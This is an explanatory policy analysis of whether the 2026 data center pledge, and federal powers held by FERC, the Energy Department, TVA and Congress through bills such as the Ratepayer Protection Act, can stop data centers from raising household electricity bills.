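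Still, the companies volunteered to pay the full cost of the power they need. If they object to a tariff because the utility would earn too much, they could propose another that protects households equally well. The weaker settlement they backed in Ohio wouldn't have done that. They backed it before the pledge, but Freedman's account suggests that signing the pledge didn't end their opposition.

Utilities have less reason to resist state tariffs, which guarantee them revenue. The Edison Electric Institute counts what it calls "fair share agreements" in 24 states, with decisions pending in six others. But it argues that there are "no one-size-fits-all solutions", which implies that it prefers state-by-state terms to a uniform standard. Such terms can suit local conditions, but they also let developers look for the state with the weakest terms.

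State legislatures have often enacted less than the pledge describes. Texas passed a law that makes large users pay the up-front cost of connecting to the grid, but rejected provisions requiring separate tariffs for them. Klaus and MacCarthy wrote in July that only parts of the pledge had become law or regulation, and only in some states.

### Has the pledge made state action easier?

Klaus and MacCarthy make the best case that the pledge could lower bills indirectly. They argue that its political effect may matter as much as its terms. A governor or legislator who wanted to charge data centers more used to risk looking hostile to AI and the jobs it brought. Once the largest companies had publicly agreed to pay, politicians could support both data centers and protection for households.

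They point to how quickly the debate changed. A year earlier, they write, the industry was still insisting that data centers would lower rates, and there was no agreement that a problem existed. Less than six months before the March pledge, the energy secretary sent FERC a 16-page directive on connecting data centers faster, which did not contain the word "ratepayer". By summer 2026, the chairman of the House energy committee was saying he wanted to put the pledge "into statute".

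Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all of which signed in March, donate to Brookings. The paper discloses this and says the donations did not influence its findings. Its main recommendation, that states adopt binding rules, would not serve a donor that wanted to avoid them. But a donor would probably like the paper's description of the pledge as a "viable framework", so that judgment deserves more scrutiny.

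A count of new tariffs also can't show whether the pledge prompted them. Ohio and Virginia adopted theirs in 2025, and public anger about bills was growing before the pledge. The companies may have signed because states were already forcing them to act, which would make the pledge more a result of state action than a cause of it.

The gas plant decision in North Carolina is better evidence for Klaus and MacCarthy's view. Three Republican commissioners rejected a plant that the state's largest utility wanted, citing a Republican president's pledge among their reasons. They might have rejected it anyway, but the pledge made it harder for anyone to call them opponents of AI or of the administration. That protection is probably most useful in states with Republican governors.

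Lower bills may not make data centers much more popular. Klaus and MacCarthy cite a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers, but only 15% of those opponents mentioned higher utility bills or energy costs as a reason, while half mentioned the effect on resources. A town could still reject a data center from a company that pays everything it promised, which weakens the commercial reason for keeping the promise.

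## What the federal government can do about electricity prices

A president can't order Duke Energy to lower a household's rate. But FERC has authority over wholesale and transmission charges, and the federal government also sells electricity itself and can stop power plants from closing. The Next Web's claim that the White House has no authority over electricity markets is therefore overstated. The analyst Nick Zenkin told Latitude Media that "real teeth could come from FERC or Congress."

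### Influence over FERC

The president nominates FERC's five members, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one party. They serve five-year terms, one of which ends each June, so a new president usually needs time to change the majority. The president also picks the chair, who runs the staff and largely decides what the commission takes up. Trump picked Laura Swett. Klaus and MacCarthy report that she said FERC would "push right up to [the] edge" of federal authority to get data centers the power they need.

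By statute, a president can remove a FERC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Trump administration considers such limits unconstitutional. It made that argument to the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter*, after the president dismissed a Federal Trade Commission member without giving any of those reasons. In February 2025, Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant draft rules to the White House for review. That order affects FERC less than some other agencies because FERC does much of its work on rates by deciding individual cases rather than by writing rules.

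Easier removal of commissioners gives a president more control over how FERC uses its powers, but it doesn't add to them. In *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), the Supreme Court held that FERC may regulate wholesale practices that affect retail prices, but may not set a retail rate. Even if FERC did everything the president wanted, it could make data centers pay more for transmission, but states would still divide the remaining costs among retail customers. FERC would also have to defend its orders in court with evidence.

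### Proposals from the Energy Department

Under section 403 of the 1977 Department of Energy Organization Act, the energy secretary can formally propose a rule on anything within FERC's authority and set a reasonable deadline for FERC to act. FERC has to consider the proposal and take final action, but it is free to reject it.

In 2017, during Trump's first term, Energy Secretary Rick Perry proposed that some regional electricity markets guarantee cost recovery for plants with 90 days of fuel on site. Customers would have paid for the guarantee, which would mainly have helped coal and nuclear plants. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) unanimously rejected the proposal in January 2018, although Trump had appointed four of its five commissioners.

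Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the same power in the October 2025 directive, which proposed federal rules for connecting customers larger than 20 megawatts to the transmission grid and asked for final action by April 30, 2026. Although the directive never mentioned ratepayers, it would have helped protect other customers by making large customers pay 100% of the cost of the network upgrades assigned to them. In the earlier example of a transmission zone, such a rule would keep a household's yearly charge at $300 instead of letting it rise to $314.

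State regulators objected that connecting a retail customer is a state matter. FERC's June orders to the grid operators came seven weeks after Wright's deadline and did not change the regional methods for dividing costs. Wright got FERC to act on data centers but not to adopt the payment rule, which was the part of his request most relevant to household bills.

### Emergency orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a plant to run in an emergency, such as a sudden jump in demand or a shortage of generation. The secretary needs nobody's agreement to do this. An order that conflicts with environmental law can last only 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

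The department used to issue these orders mostly for storms and heat waves. In May 2025 it ordered Consumers Energy to keep running the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which was about to close, and then kept renewing the order. It later issued similar orders for plants in other states, including Pennsylvania, Indiana and Colorado.

Consumers Energy put the net cost of running Campbell at $80 million through September 2025, or about $600,000 a day. FERC let the company recover the money from customers across the northern and central parts of the Midcontinent grid operator's region. That comes to a few dollars each for tens of millions of people, but the cost continues for as long as the orders do. This increase in household bills is the most direct example of a White House policy changing what households pay.

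The orders may also reduce some costs, because a plant that stays open adds supply, which can lower wholesale prices when power is short. But 90-day orders are a poor basis for a capacity auction for supply needed years ahead, and the department can't use them to build a new plant. Opponents of the Campbell orders, including Michigan's attorney general, argued in court that a retirement planned years in advance isn't an emergency.

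Section 202(c) is much better suited to the pledge's promise about backup generators. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department authorized grid operators in Texas and the Mid-Atlantic to call on backup generation at data centers and other large sites. An emergency order is much stronger than the pledge, under which companies make their generators available "whenever possible".

### Where Washington sets the rates

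The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal body, does set electricity rates in parts of seven southeastern states. It supplies about 10 million people, mostly through local utilities that buy its power. Its board sets the wholesale rates and regulates what those utilities charge. The president appoints the nine directors with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them. Trump removed three in 2025, which left the board without a quorum for months.

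The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) signed the pledge in July and has more authority to carry it out than almost any other signer. One of the original seven companies, xAI, has a large data center in Memphis. The city's utility serves the site with TVA power, and TVA's board had to approve the arrangement in 2024 because of its size. The board could require xAI to pay for the power plants and lines the site needs, and it would not need a state commission's approval to do so.

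Even at TVA, the president can't simply order lower bills. The utility funds itself, and by law its rates must cover its costs. Its board raised base rates by 4.5% in 2023 and 5.25% in 2024, partly to pay for new plants. If directors held rates down for political reasons, TVA would have to borrow more or build less, and customers would pay for that later.

The Energy Department also contains four power marketing administrations, the largest of which is Bonneville, in the Northwest. They sell electricity from federal dams, mainly at wholesale to city utilities and cooperatives. They charge rates that recover their costs, and FERC reviews those rates. A local board or a state commission then decides what households pay.

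Under a 1980 law, a local utility can't use Bonneville's cheapest power to serve a single customer whose demand grows by an average of 10 megawatts or more within a year. The utility has to pay Bonneville a higher rate for that customer's power or buy it elsewhere, which keeps the low-cost power for other customers. The rule applies to every industry, though a company can avoid it by growing more slowly. The law shows that Congress can write a federal version of the pledge's main idea. Bonneville can apply the rule because the government owns the power it sells.

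### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Most Americans don't buy federal power, so a national rule for them would have to come from Congress. The bill that has come closest to the pledge is the Ratepayer Protection Act. Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) describes it as codifying parts of the pledge. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), the version that a House committee took up in July, contains a two-part standard:

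- A utility's rate for a large data center must be designed to recover "the full, incremental cost" of any generation, transmission or distribution upgrade needed to serve it, even if the data center cancels its contract or stops buying power.
- Before the utility builds the upgrade, the data center must provide financial assurances or contribute money to cover the cost.

The standard covers data centers with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts at one site or campus, four times the 25-megawatt threshold in Virginia and Ohio. It applies only to data centers that request or sign a contract after the bill becomes law, and existing data centers keep their terms.

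This wording is more precise than the pledge's. "Incremental" means the cost that the data center adds, which settles part of the argument over what "full cost" means. In the earlier example, a rate that met the standard would recover all of the $400 million a year that the data center added, and each household would keep paying $500 instead of $583.

The word "incremental" could also work against households. If the utility has spare capacity and the data center adds only $100 million in costs, the company could argue that it owes only that amount. Households would then still pay $500, rather than the $458 they would pay under averaging. The text does not prohibit a commission from charging more than the incremental cost, but it does not require it to do so.

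### Having to consider a standard

The more serious weakness is that no state would have to adopt the standard. The bill adds it to a list in the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA), which requires a commission to hold a public hearing on each standard and decide in writing, based on the evidence, whether to adopt it.

Under the bill, commissions would have one year to start the process and two years to finish it. Large city utilities and cooperatives would go through the same process themselves. If the bill had become law in October 2026, some decisions would not have come until October 2028, and a new rate might have needed another proceeding after that.

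Many states would not have to do anything under the bill, which exempts a utility if its state has already adopted a comparable standard, if the commission has held a proceeding to consider one, or if the legislature has voted on one. As written, the last exemption applies even if the legislature voted no, so a legislature that rejected protections for households would have exempted its commission from considering the question again.

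Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" a change already under way in the states (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). That seems right, and the bill would have the most effect in states where nobody has yet raised the issue, because it forces a public hearing with evidence. PURPA also gives utilities, their customers and the energy secretary a right to take part. The administration could therefore send lawyers to argue for the pledge's terms before a state commission, which would probably be more useful than holding another signing ceremony.

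Experience with PURPA doesn't suggest that states would converge on one answer. Congress added net metering, which credits households for the solar power they send to the grid, to the same list in 2005, and states still have very different rules on it. Considering a standard costs little, however. CBO expected only a small increase in administrative costs from a similar bill that would have added to states' duties under PURPA (*H.R. 3628, as reported by the House Committee on Energy and Commerce*, 2025).

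### Should the rule cover steel mills too?

The bill originally covered any non-residential customer of 100 megawatts or more. Committee leaders narrowed it to data centers just before the committee debated it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*. The committee then approved it 52–0. The Data Center Coalition objected that the change left customers exposed to costs from other growing industries.

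The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* argues for putting data centers and other large users under one rule and in one rate class, because a steel mill or chip factory that draws 100 megawatts creates the same demand on the grid as a data center of that size. On cost alone this is hard to dispute. A substation costs the same whichever customer needs it, and households that have to pay for an unused one pay the same amount whether it was built for a data center or a factory.

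The case for treating data centers separately depends on risk. Ohio's commission had evidence that data centers were requesting several times central Ohio's peak demand, and no steel company was requesting power on that scale. Manufacturers also tend to employ more people per megawatt, which matters to legislators but doesn't affect the cost of transformers and other grid equipment.

A broad rule with terms suited to the risk, like Virginia's, would be better because it would protect households if the next wave of demand came from somewhere else, and it would be easier to defend in court. E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill* suggested that the narrower version could invite lawsuits. Congress generally needs only a rational reason to treat industries differently, but state laws prohibit undue discrimination, so a state commission that adopted the standard would probably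 be easier to challenge.

### Blocked in the Senate

The day after the House passed the bill, Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, asked the Senate to approve it without a recorded vote. Husted had written a similar bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026). Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected because the standard was voluntary, and he offered a bill with a mandatory standard instead. Ohio's other senator, Bernie Moreno, objected to Heinrich's bill.

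On September 30 a Senate vote to take up the House bill failed 57–43, three short of the 60 votes needed. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reports that four Democrats voted in favor. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless". Republican leader John Thune accused Democrats of trying to deny his party a win before an election.

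Schumer and Husted may both have been partly right. Schumer described the bill accurately, but a weak bill that makes some states hold hearings is still better for households than no bill. Husted's claim that the bill was the only available way to lower electricity prices was much less accurate. The standard applies only to new contracts, so at best it would prevent some future increases.

The bill has been stalled since that vote and will expire if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

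### Rival bills

Democrats soon got a vote on a stronger measure, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate passed 62–33 on November 19. Most of its nearly 500 pages are about faster permits for power plants, pipelines and transmission lines. But it would also direct federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026).

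Trump urged the Senate to pass the bill, according to MPR News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). He had promoted a voluntary pledge in July and was backing mandatory charges by November, although his public praise was for the energy projects. The House had passed a narrower permitting bill in 2025 and still had to approve the Senate's version.

Heinrich's office, citing the consultancy Grid Strategies, says data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy. If all of the extra money, an average of $3.5 billion a year, went to the country's roughly 140 million residential customers, each would save about $25 a year. They would probably save less, because factories and shops also pay for transmission, and because the bill would make the federal charge mandatory but let states decide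 whether to use the money to reduce existing customers' rates.

*Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight* (Lavelle, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the bill would speed up the data center boom, as opponents fear. Both sides could be right, since each data center might pay more of its own costs while the number of data centers grew. The effect on household bills would depend on whether faster permits brought new power plants sooner than new demand. Environmental groups also object to provisions that have little to do with rates, such as limits on lawsuits and weaker pollution reviews.

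The GRID Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in February 2026, would push data centers onto power sources separate from the public grid. California Democrat Adam Schiff's proposed Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act would give large customers priority in connecting only if they met terms similar to the pledge's. The *Power for the People Act of 2026* would promote separate waiting lists and rate classes for data centers.

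| Bill | How it would protect other customers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | States consider making new data centers pay for upgrades | States can say no |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Federal regulators make large data centers pay | States decide whether households get the money |
| GRID Act | Data centers use separate power sources | They no longer help pay for the existing grid |
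| Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act | Companies accept the terms in return for faster connection | A company that can wait doesn't have to accept |

The GRID Act would protect households most completely from an expensive new data center, because it would also keep that data center's demand out of the regional auction. But it would prevent the savings that are possible when a data center uses spare capacity, and data centers with their own gas plants would still compete with utilities for gas and turbines.

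The politics may change in January. Several Democrats wanted to wait for the new Congress, in which their party will be stronger, before passing any energy bill. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, called the Ratepayer Protection Act and similar bills "not nearly enough" and wants a national moratorium on new data centers, according to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*.

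### Could Congress take over retail rates?

Congress set the division between federal and state authority over utilities in the Federal Power Act, and it could probably change that division. The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, and the Supreme Court has treated electricity as a basic part of that commerce. Klaus and MacCarthy argue that bills in Congress won't resolve the problem because the authority to regulate utilities "rests at the state level—not federal," but this is true only under current law.

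The Constitution limits how Congress can involve state regulators. In *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), the Supreme Court narrowly upheld PURPA, reasoning that because Congress could have taken over the field entirely, it could take the milder step of asking states to consider its standards. In later cases, including *Printz v. United States* (1997), the court ruled that Congress can't order state officials to run a federal program. A law commanding every state commission to adopt the pledge's terms would therefore be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. Giving the job to FERC, as the Senate's November bill does, would be legally safer.

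A national rule would prevent developers from looking for the state with the weakest terms, and it would make one regulator responsible for both states when a data center in Virginia raises prices in Ohio. Abe Silverman of Johns Hopkins told Latitude Media that in a different political environment he would call this a job for Congress. He expects bold state leaders to provide the solution, though he also thinks FERC and PJM have to act.

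Full federal control of household rates would be a mistake. The country has almost 3,000 electric utilities, and FERC has roughly 1,500 employees, who already regulate transmission, wholesale markets and gas pipelines. They would also have to judge storm repairs in Florida and wildfire costs in California. A bad federal decision would affect the whole country, leaving no states under different rules to compare it with. Presidents would also face pressure to hold rates down before elections.

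A narrower law would avoid most of these problems. Congress could set a minimum payment for very large new customers, let states require more, and leave the rest of the electricity bill to the states.

### Which power fits which promise

For now, federal officials would have to enforce the pledge piece by piece, using powers that Congress created for other purposes.

| Commitment in the pledge | Closest existing federal power | Its limit |
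|---|---|---|
| Build, bring or buy new supply | TVA's board can require it of customers in its region | FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to favor data centers that bring supply |
| Pay for delivery infrastructure | FERC can approve transmission agreements and rates | It has no power over local wires |
| Accept separate rates and pay for unused power | TVA's board can set such terms; FERC can require minimum payments for transmission | State commissions decide the retail terms elsewhere |
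| Hire locally | None in electricity law | Federal agencies would need a contract with the company |
| Lend backup generators | The Energy Department can issue emergency orders | The orders are temporary |

A contract could cover all five of the pledge's commitments. The Energy Department has offered some of its land for data centers, including sites at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. As the landlord, it could write the commitments into each lease, with amounts, dates and penalties, and evict a company that broke them. These leases would reach only a small share of data centers, but the administration could start using them without action by Congress, FERC or state commissions.
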